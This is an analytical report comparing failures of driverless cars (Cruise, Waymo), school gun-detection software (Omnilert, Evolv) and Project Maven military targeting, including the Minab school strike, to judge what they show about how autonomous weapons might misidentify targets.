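| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The taxi's software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands for an unidentified object |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again to pull over |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

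In the second movement, the taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the usual sense. The trouble began when the taxi's system mislabelled the collision.

After any collision, Cruise's software used the object's tracked position just before impact to estimate which side of the car it had struck. But the woman was so close to the bumper that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software instructed the car to pull over into the outermost lane.

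The taxi was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed where it was, but Cruise's digital map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because of a mismatch in wheel speeds, caused by her body resisting its movement.

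Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the software should have waited for remote staff before moving the taxi at all. He notes that staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, by which time the taxi was already pulling over. He also suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because people had criticised its stranded taxis for blocking traffic.

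Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the taxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is just when she landed in its lane. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure, because a taxi that braked when the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to spare. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only for conflicts with the taxi's own path.

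It is unclear how much of this was a failure of learned perception. Exponent describes the path-prediction software as a deep-learning model, but most of its account of perception is redacted. The choice between an emergency stop and a pullover seems to have followed a written rule. Cruise's software at first labelled the woman correctly, whereas Uber's never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian. But in both crashes the software failed to keep track of a person, and a fixed procedure then caused that failure to result in harm.

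An earlier Cruise crash, in March 2023, is a clearer example of a model's error. The car ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise blamed a model that had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. Extra sensors can't prevent this kind of crash if the software discards their readings whenever they conflict with the model's prediction.

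After a first strike, a weapon could make an error like the one in San Francisco. Its software would have to work out what it had hit and whether the target was still a threat, perhaps through smoke and with outdated tracking data. If it recorded the hit as a miss, its rules might call for a second shot, even if the people now beside the wreck were rescuers.

### Waymo's recalls

US carmakers can recall software by reporting a defect to NHTSA and updating the cars remotely. Waymo's first recall followed two crashes in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes when a Waymo taxi hit the pickup. A few minutes later, another Waymo taxi hit it too. Waymo said its software had mispredicted how the pickup would move. The crashes are a small example of the shared-software problem, since two cars running the same software met the same unusual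 object and made the same mistake.

In May 2024, a Waymo taxi pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. The company said its software had given the pole too low a score for the damage a collision would cause. By that account, the software's error was in weighing the obstacle rather than in detecting it.

The school-bus violations have been harder to fix. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo taxis. In one, a taxi stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had finished installing a fix by mid-November 2025, and in December it announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents came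 after the fix, and in November 2026 it opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. It has not yet reached a conclusion.

The recall concerned taxis that passed a bus after slowing or stopping. Their software had apparently detected a reason to stop, so the fault may lie in the decision to start again. A recall in November 2026 concerned taxis that similarly did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, writes that Waymo is still working on a remedy for this second error.

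Waymo's failures at closed freeway lanes look more like a recognition problem. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) describes a June 2026 recall of almost 4,000 taxis whose software could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures. According to Rivers, taxis were in 11 further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The second November recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's taxis. The remedy for now is to keep them off freeways, but an army may not be able to avoid the kind of terrain in which its software fails.

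### Crashes per million miles

A list of failures gets longer as a fleet grows, even if each car is becoming safer. A failure rate corrects for this by dividing the number of failures by exposure, which for cars usually means distance driven.

Waymo's newest figures cover 271 million driverless miles. The company says it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). It puts the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*), which implies roughly 1,025 expected crashes and 185 actual ones.

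The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also published an independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the resulting rates, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues provide an earlier comparison for Waymo.

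| Type of crash and period | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With injury, to October 2023 (Kusano and colleagues) | 7.14 million | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% lower |
| Police-reportable, July 2021 to December 2024 (IIHS) | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| With injury, Waymo's figures of September 2026 | 271 million | About 0.7 | About 3.8 | 82% lower |

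The rates in the last row are calculated from the published totals. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports that Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week by June. At 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would have nearly three a week, or about 150 a year at that rate. Human drivers would have about 15 a week over the same distance.

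Each percentage depends on the human baseline. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* compares Waymo's taxis with a baseline drawn from state mileage data and police-reported crashes, matched to the taxis' vehicle type, road types and locations. This baseline matches the driving conditions reasonably well, but it includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a taxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

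The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless taxis did not use freeways in the study period, whereas 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Driverless taxis also often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are in the car. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California.

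Empty seats cannot explain most of the gap, because the 68% figure includes crashes in which no one was hurt. An empty taxi is also no safer for pedestrians, yet Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer crashes that injured them. But the results vary by city. Carrier Management (2026) gives a rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small.

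The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes is uncertain because it rests on so few crashes. Alvarez's 94% corresponds to 45 fewer crashes, which implies about 48 expected and three actual ones. At the usual 95% confidence level, a count of three is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the real reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, before allowing for any error in the baseline.

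A rate per mile also averages over everything a taxi encounters. Waymo's taxis can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle school buses badly, because stopped buses are a tiny part of their driving. A more useful figure would be violations per stopped school bus, before and after the fix. Without that figure, the fact that most violations came after the fix does not prove that it had no effect, since a growing fleet has been driving with it for a year. For a weapon, a comparable figure would be wrongful attacks per civilian person or vehicle observed, since a rate per hour of flight would be a poor measure of the risk to people on the ground.

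### Improvement since 2018

Driving software now performs far better than the Tempe crash would suggest, and the improvement was already visible in the Cruise crash. Uber's software had held back emergency braking for a second, whereas Cruise's sent a braking command within 0.2 seconds of predicting an imminent collision, even though it no longer recognised the object as a pedestrian. Cruise's software also treated any non-vehicle it hit as a possible person, so the intermittent pedestrian label did not affect its response after the impact.

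Waymo's record makes the Tempe crash a poor guide to how often a mature driving system hits someone. But a new targeting system might not perform as well, because Waymo achieved its rates on city streets it had mapped in advance, where the same fleet covered the same areas every day and engineers corrected reported failures. When its taxis moved on to freeways, they drove into construction zones, and continued to do so after a recall.

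The published rates also don't show steady progress. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes was 85% over the first seven million miles and is 82% now. This isn't evidence of decline, because the baseline may have changed between calculations and the taxis now drive harder routes. It suggests that in recent years Waymo has extended a good record to new places more than it has improved on it.

Waymo's results in Atlanta are the best evidence that its safety performance can carry over to a new city. Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes there than the human baseline over 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference. Yet Atlanta schools also recorded six school-bus violations, so good general performance did not ensure correct behaviour in a specific situation where children were at risk.

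The Atlanta data also show how much driving it takes to establish that the worst outcomes are rare. Over those 5.4 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having none. To show with 95% confidence that it was safer, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo covers that distance in less than four weeks. Armed forces are unlikely to have nearly that many encounters in which someone later checks whether the software was right.

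## Gun-detection software in schools and transit

Driving accidents are mostly evidence about missed detections, which are usually the deadly error for a car, whereas the deadly error for a weapon is usually a false alarm. Gun-detection software may be a better civilian comparison. Some schools now use it to search camera footage for guns, and its false alarms can bring armed police.

| System | What a false alarm can do | What a miss can do |
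|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | The car brakes for nothing and another may hit it from behind | The car hits a person or vehicle |
| Weapon searching for targets | It attacks civilians or friendly forces | The target escapes |
| Air defence | It shoots down a harmless aircraft | A missile hits the people it protects |
| Gun detector | Armed police confront a harmless person | A gunman gets further before anyone responds |

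Exceptions include a weapon whose software misses civilians near its target. But crash records are a poor source of evidence on false alarms, because most needless braking doesn't end in a crash and so isn't recorded there.

Gun detection is the civilian case most like air defence, where a missed threat and a false alarm can both kill. Designers who fear missing a gun have a reason to set a low threshold and flag anything doubtful, much as designers of air-defence systems have a reason to use broad criteria for identifying incoming missiles.

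### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a possible gun in the school's camera footage. Police arrived 19 minutes after the alert and some of them pointed guns at him, but they found only the crisp packet.

Staff at Omnilert and the school district review alerts from Omnilert's software before anyone calls the police. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that the software estimates how likely an object is to be a threat. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff check the images before forwarding them to the district. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for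 information.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
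| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal had missed the cancellation, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general thought that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

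Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The watchdog recommended reviewing that number and having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. It also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

On the Vincennes, a mistaken "F-14" label spread through the crew even though their consoles showed the correct data. At Kenwood, officials explicitly withdrew the mistaken label 17 minutes before the police arrived, but the officers still received it as a live threat.

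Early reports described the police handcuffing only Allen. He and three friends sued on 17 November 2026, and *Omnilert*, a case page from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, says that officers handcuffed and searched all four. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the complaint describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with guns drawn. One officer allegedly told the boys, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". These are allegations, but if the remark is accurate, the boys' calm was one of the last safeguards.

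### Omnilert's defence

Omnilert and the school district said the technology had worked as intended. Omnilert's spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it had made it look like a gun, and that it still looked like one to most people. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has not shared the image, citing its privacy policy.

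The watchdog's explanation partly agrees with Omnilert's. The software reacted to more than the crisp packet. Allen was holding something at a slight angle near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly past his fingers. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, but a confidence score means little unless it has been tested.

Omnilert's defence is reasonable for the software itself, since a detector meant to give early warning should flag doubtful objects and let people reject the mistakes. The system depends heavily on that review. According to the watchdog's figures, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. Out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four needed the police.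 A weapon that fired as soon as the software flagged an object would act without that review.

The lawsuit uses the second figure to argue that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, some of those alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Guns are also rare in schools, so most alarms would be false even from a very good detector, as with Patriot. Neither figure gives the chance that the software will flag a harmless object, because that would require a count of all the harmless objects it examined.

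The defence is much weaker for the system as a whole. Omnilert's reviewers, who are part of its service, repeated the software's error and forwarded the image as a verified gun. Three officials then rejected it within two minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the object looks like a gun to most people. Automation bias could explain the reviewers' mistake, but so could a confusing image.

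Allen is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The watchdog found none, noting that the software analyzes moving objects and does not use race. This doesn't fully answer the concern, because a learned model can make more errors with one group than another even if race is not an input. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test, but neither The Baltimore Banner nor WMAR mentions such a comparison.

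Another Maryland district's experience suggests that the rules for handling alerts matter a great deal. In Charles County, Omnilert's alerts go only to the district's security team. The team's director told The Baltimore Banner that the district had had no false positives, but also described contacting parents when the software flagged children with toy weapons. A toy gun reported as a gun is a false alarm by the definition used for cars and missiles, but the security team handled these cases by telephone.

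A few weeks after the Kenwood error, police responding to another Omnilert alert searched Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school that switched off a different detector, Wi-AI, because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school had agreed to help train the product, so some errors were predictable.

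### The undetected gun at Antioch High School

Nine months before the Kenwood alert, Omnilert's software gave no warning of a real gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself.

The school district and Omnilert gave different explanations. A district spokesman said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive told CNN that the gun was not visible to the cameras, according to Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*.

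Omnilert later gave a more detailed account, which WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting* prints in full. The district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those cameras was in the cafeteria, and it faced a different part of the room. Omnilert also believes the shooter kept the gun hidden until he used it.

It is unclear from public accounts whether the failure at Antioch was one of camera coverage or of learned perception. If Omnilert is right, no picture of the gun reached the model, so coverage failed. The other possibility is that the gun was in view but too small in the image for the model to detect. Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman wounded, sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that it had not adequately disclosed limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. His allegations have not been proven in court.

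According to Omnilert, the gun at Antioch was outside the camera's view. If so, a lower detection threshold would not have caught it, and the threshold setting cannot explain both the miss at Antioch and the false alarm at Kenwood.

Omnilert argues that the software was working at Antioch, because the same cafeteria camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns. The alert shows that the software was running, but not that it would have detected the shooter's pistol at a distance. It also shows that recognising a weapon is different from recognising a threat, since the software correctly identified guns held by people who had come to help. A targeting system that treated every armed person as an enemy would attack friendly soldiers even if it never misidentified an object.

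In both schools, the company says its product did what it was meant to do. Each claim is plausible if the product is judged only by what it was designed to do, just as carmakers could say they never designed their emergency braking for crossing trucks. But a school or an army needs to know how often the whole system catches real guns and how often it sends armed people after harmless people. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union and Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, told CNN that no data yet prove such software is effective at preventing school shootings.

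### New York's subway scanners

New York City tested a different kind of detector, made by Evolv, in its subway in the summer of 2024. The scanners look like walk-through metal detectors, and the company says they use advanced sensors and AI to tell weapons from other items (City & State, 2024). They do not search camera footage for guns, so the trial provides little evidence about image recognition. However, the number of scans is available, unlike in the school cases.

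ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the police figures for 30 days at 20 stations:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 |
| False alarms | 118 (4.29% of scans) |
| Knives | 12 |
| Guns | 0 |

If each knife set off one alarm, 118 of the 130 alarms (91%) were false. The police did not say whether the knives were illegal or tools that passengers may carry, such as pocket knives. Counting those tools as false alarms would raise the share. At the trial's rate, scanning a million passengers would produce about 43,000 false alarms.

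The scanners found no guns, which could mean that nobody who walked through had one or that the scanners missed some. The police did not publish how many passengers refused a scan, and someone with a gun had a reason to refuse or use another entrance. To measure how often the scanners miss guns, testers would need to send people through with guns and count how many the scanners detect.

That allowed people to reach opposite conclusions about the programme. Mayor Eric Adams called it "very impressive" after the trial ended, according to ArcaMax, while the Legal Aid Society, which provides lawyers to people who cannot afford them, called it a "failed pilot". Evolv settled a case in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, accused it of falsely claiming that its scanners could detect all weapons. After the Antioch shooting, Nashville's schools began installing Evolv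 scanners alongside Omnilert.

### Gun detectors on the five tests

Gun detection resembles autonomous weapons more closely than driving does, both in its task and in its harmful error. The software has to decide whether a person is carrying a weapon, and a false alarm can put a harmless person in front of armed officers. Unlike a missile strike, though, a false alarm leaves the officers a chance to look before they shoot. At Kenwood, they searched Allen and discovered the mistake.

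Omnilert's product closely resembles a weapon that identifies targets from images, since it uses AI trained to find weapons in video. Evolv's scanners resemble one less closely. The Kenwood alert is not good evidence that learned models make errors no person would make, because Omnilert's reviewers made the same error.

Conditions in schools only partly match those on a battlefield. School cameras are fixed and operate in familiar places, without smoke or gunfire. But some people hide their weapons, so gun detectors face more deliberate concealment than the perception systems in cars do. Real weapons are also far more common on a battlefield than in a school, so a smaller share of weapon reports would be false there, but the reports still wouldn't show which armed people are enemies.

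Omnilert's alert reviewers do a job like that of officers who approve targets proposed by a decision-support system. At Kenwood, the reviewers reached the right answer, but an armed response followed anyway. A military reviewer's rejection would likewise have to reach everyone who had already seen the proposed target.

The public record on gun-detection software is much less detailed than the record on car crashes. The NTSB published how Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg at each moment, but no comparable log from Kenwood or Antioch is public. Even the number of cameras in Baltimore County is uncertain, since the district reports more than 7,000 and the watchdog 9,500. New York's police summarised their trial in four sentences.

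## Machine learning in military targeting from Project Maven to Minab

The US armed forces have used machine learning to find targets since at least December 2017, so military cases can add to the evidence from cars and gun detectors about how learned perception fails. A military failure with a full public record would be better evidence than either, because the task, surroundings and consequences would match those of autonomous weapons. How far military cases can replace civilian ones depends on what outsiders know about the software's role.

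Most of the American cases involve Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for bringing AI into targeting. Google withdrew from the programme in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the programme's two main products. One is a set of computer-vision models trained to detect objects in footage from drones and other sensors. The other is the Maven Smart System, which combines many intelligence feeds on one screen and helps staff plan strikes. People use "Maven" for both products, which can make a mistake in a database sound like a failure of image recognition.

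Neither product fires a weapon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington research institute, explains that the software flags objects of interest and human analysts are responsible for checking its labels. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, and in that respect a driverless taxi is more like an autonomous weapon than Maven is.

### Recognition in unfamiliar terrain

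The journalist Katrina Manson gives accuracy figures for the first Maven models in *Project Maven* (2026). In new terrain with uncertain conditions, their detection accuracy was below 30%, and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's reporting. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Roads, buildings and vehicles look different elsewhere, so distribution shift is a likely explanation for the low accuracy.

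The figures are hard to interpret because "detection accuracy" can mean at least two things. Suppose 100 vehicles are in view. One model flags 30 objects, all of them vehicles, so it misses 70 vehicles but raises no false alarms. Another flags 300 objects, of which 90 are vehicles, so it misses only 10 vehicles but gives analysts 210 false reports to reject. Someone could describe either model as 30% accurate, because the first finds 30% of the vehicles and 30% of the second's reports are correct.

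These models are also about nine years old, and image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the figures are a poor estimate of how often a current model errs. But they do show that a military model can perform very badly outside the conditions it was built for, which until now has been inferred from cars.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and a third man, Barakat, lost his right arm.

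Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were friends on their way home after a day's work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only this year, in Manson's book.

If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, as its developers had built it to do. The mistake was to treat the vehicle as hostile, and the published accounts do not establish whether the software suggested this or only drew attention to the vehicle. Shabibi's description of an "AI-powered attack" goes further than the evidence supports, because a person decided to attack and outsiders do not know what else that person had seen or heard.

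Barisha shows a limit of the driving cases. A car must avoid hitting a van ahead whoever is inside, so detecting the van provides most of the information it needs. A weapon must also determine whether the people inside are fighters, and an image from the air may contain nothing that shows this. The driving accidents are evidence about detecting and labelling objects, which is only the first part of the task. The gun detector at Antioch High School had the same limit when it correctly recognised guns that belonged to the police.

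Better detection can increase the harm. If the human observers at Barisha had not noticed the vehicle, the three men would have been left alone. A detector that finds more vehicles gives a commander more decisions to make, and some of the extra decisions will be wrong if identification does not improve as well.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's software arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Airwars has counted alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, which allows a comparison of the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny gives the counts:

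| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows. If strikes had continued to kill an average of 0.39 civilians each, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. More frequent strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes for about 19.

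The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The proportion rose from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but a gap that large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed. The increase in the number of strikes is much clearer, and it is consistent with Maven's aim of finding more targets and attacking them sooner.

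But the rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without new software.

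Shabibi's article in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), finds no evidence of reduced harm. That finding is fair, but the same data cannot show that Maven increased harm, although the headline could lead readers to think that AI caused the rise in deaths. The article says that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it close to impossible to draw significant conclusions. A useful comparison would need strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

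Manson's interviews suggest why the programme began in Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called the country "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts such as Iraq, and Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower. A false identification was still as dangerous for the people under the drones as it would have been anywhere else.

### Machine vision on Ukrainian and Russian drones

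Small attack drones in Ukraine use learned perception closer to the moment of impact. In the simplest arrangement, a pilot selects a target on a video screen, and the software tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone on its final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software does not have to determine whether the target is legitimate.

Software that tracks a target chosen by a pilot is likely to make different errors from software that searches for targets itself. A tracker may lose a vehicle behind trees or smoke, or switch to another one nearby, and the pilot may no longer have a working link to correct it. Software that chooses the target also needs a classifier, and could select a civilian lorry with high confidence when a pilot would have rejected it. The reported autonomous targeting on Russia's Lancet drones may be of this second kind, but the reports do not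 establish how often crews use it.

Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that such guidance raises the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is good evidence that the software helps drones reach what they are aiming at, but almost no evidence about misidentification, because a drone that accurately hits the wrong vehicle could count as a success.

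The failures are just as hard to interpret. Some failed drones presumably lost their targets, but others will have crashed, run out of power or hit a net. To study perception errors, an investigator would need the drone's video, the software's detections and an independent identification of what the drone hit. The impact usually destroys the drone, and the two armies have little reason to publish recordings of their mistakes.

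### How a school stayed on a target list

The best-known disaster that people have linked to military AI seems to have begun with an old record. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Munitions experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Of the countries fighting, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks.

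The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the same compound. Several accounts together give this history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound |
| By 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2018 | Images show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
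| 2019 | An intelligence analyst records the changes in a system with no connection to the main targeting database |
| February 2026 | The database still lists the site as military, and US forces strike it |

Airwars cites a New York Times report that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The missiles then flew to those coordinates. The Tomahawk does not use machine learning to find a fixed target, as Cummings's 2019 essay explains, so there is no sign of a perception failure in the weapon itself.

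People had several opportunities to catch the error. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July) cites sources who say senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. A separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database.

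The staff responsible for preventing civilian deaths did not review the target either. In *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Russian-language account of a Bloomberg investigation, Калинин (2026) reports that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90% and that CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

### Blaming people and blaming the software

Officials told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one cause of the strike, along with the old intelligence and outdated satellite images. The Maven Smart System combines data from more than 150 sources, and some CENTCOM staff had expected it to detect stale or contradictory intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike.

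Albergotti (2026) instead blames human error in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article from March. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed the changes in the images or failed to record them. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, so the article calls the early speculation about it wrong.

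These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, since both attribute the false military label to people. They still disagree over whether staff checked less carefully because they thought the software would check for them. Bloomberg's sources are better placed on that point, because they took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, whereas Semafor published less than three weeks after the strike. The title of Erfan's (2026) partisan newsletter piece, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes too far, since the officials named AI as only one of several causes.

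By Bloomberg's account, staff in the Minab case trusted the absence of a warning from a system whose maker says it was not responsible for giving one. This form of over-reliance also differs from accepting a machine's wrong answer. Tesla's driver assistance created a similar problem when it did not warn drivers that glare or fog had blinded its cameras.

CNN's account complicates this explanation, because if commanders were already overriding warnings about old intelligence, a further warning from Maven might have made no difference. Both accounts may be right but describe different people, with senior officers ignoring the warnings and more junior staff assuming that the software had checked the details. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell which failure mattered more.

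Albergotti's claim that AI would probably not have made this error is plausible but untested. A model that compared old and new satellite images could well have detected a new wall and a playground, and the surveillance tool in The New Arab's report apparently did detect the changes. But according to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally request such a comparison only after noticing an anomaly themselves, so the software usually can't catch changes they overlook.

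After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inaccuracies that human reviewers have missed, according to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg report. The addition shows that Palantir thought such a check was feasible, but not that the earlier version was defective. Similarly, Uber's later software changes do not prove what Uber knew before the Tempe crash.

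### Speed and the number of targets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

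A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers had longer than that for each target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared much of the list in advance. But the pace still affects how many old errors lead to attacks, because with faster planning the military would reach outdated entries sooner and have less time to remove them. If one entry in 500 were as outdated as the one for Minab, 1,000 strikes would include about two such sites, and 13,000 would include about 26.

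The real share of bad entries in the target list is unknown. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told Congress in May that his staff had examined 39 incidents from a newspaper article and found that only Minab matched a US strike. Nobody has published a check of the whole list, and if an outdated entry led to a strike on an empty building, it might attract no attention.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that past civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. His explanation fits Minab better than an algorithmic malfunction does. It also means the software could have contributed by speeding up the error, even if every output accurately reflected the data.

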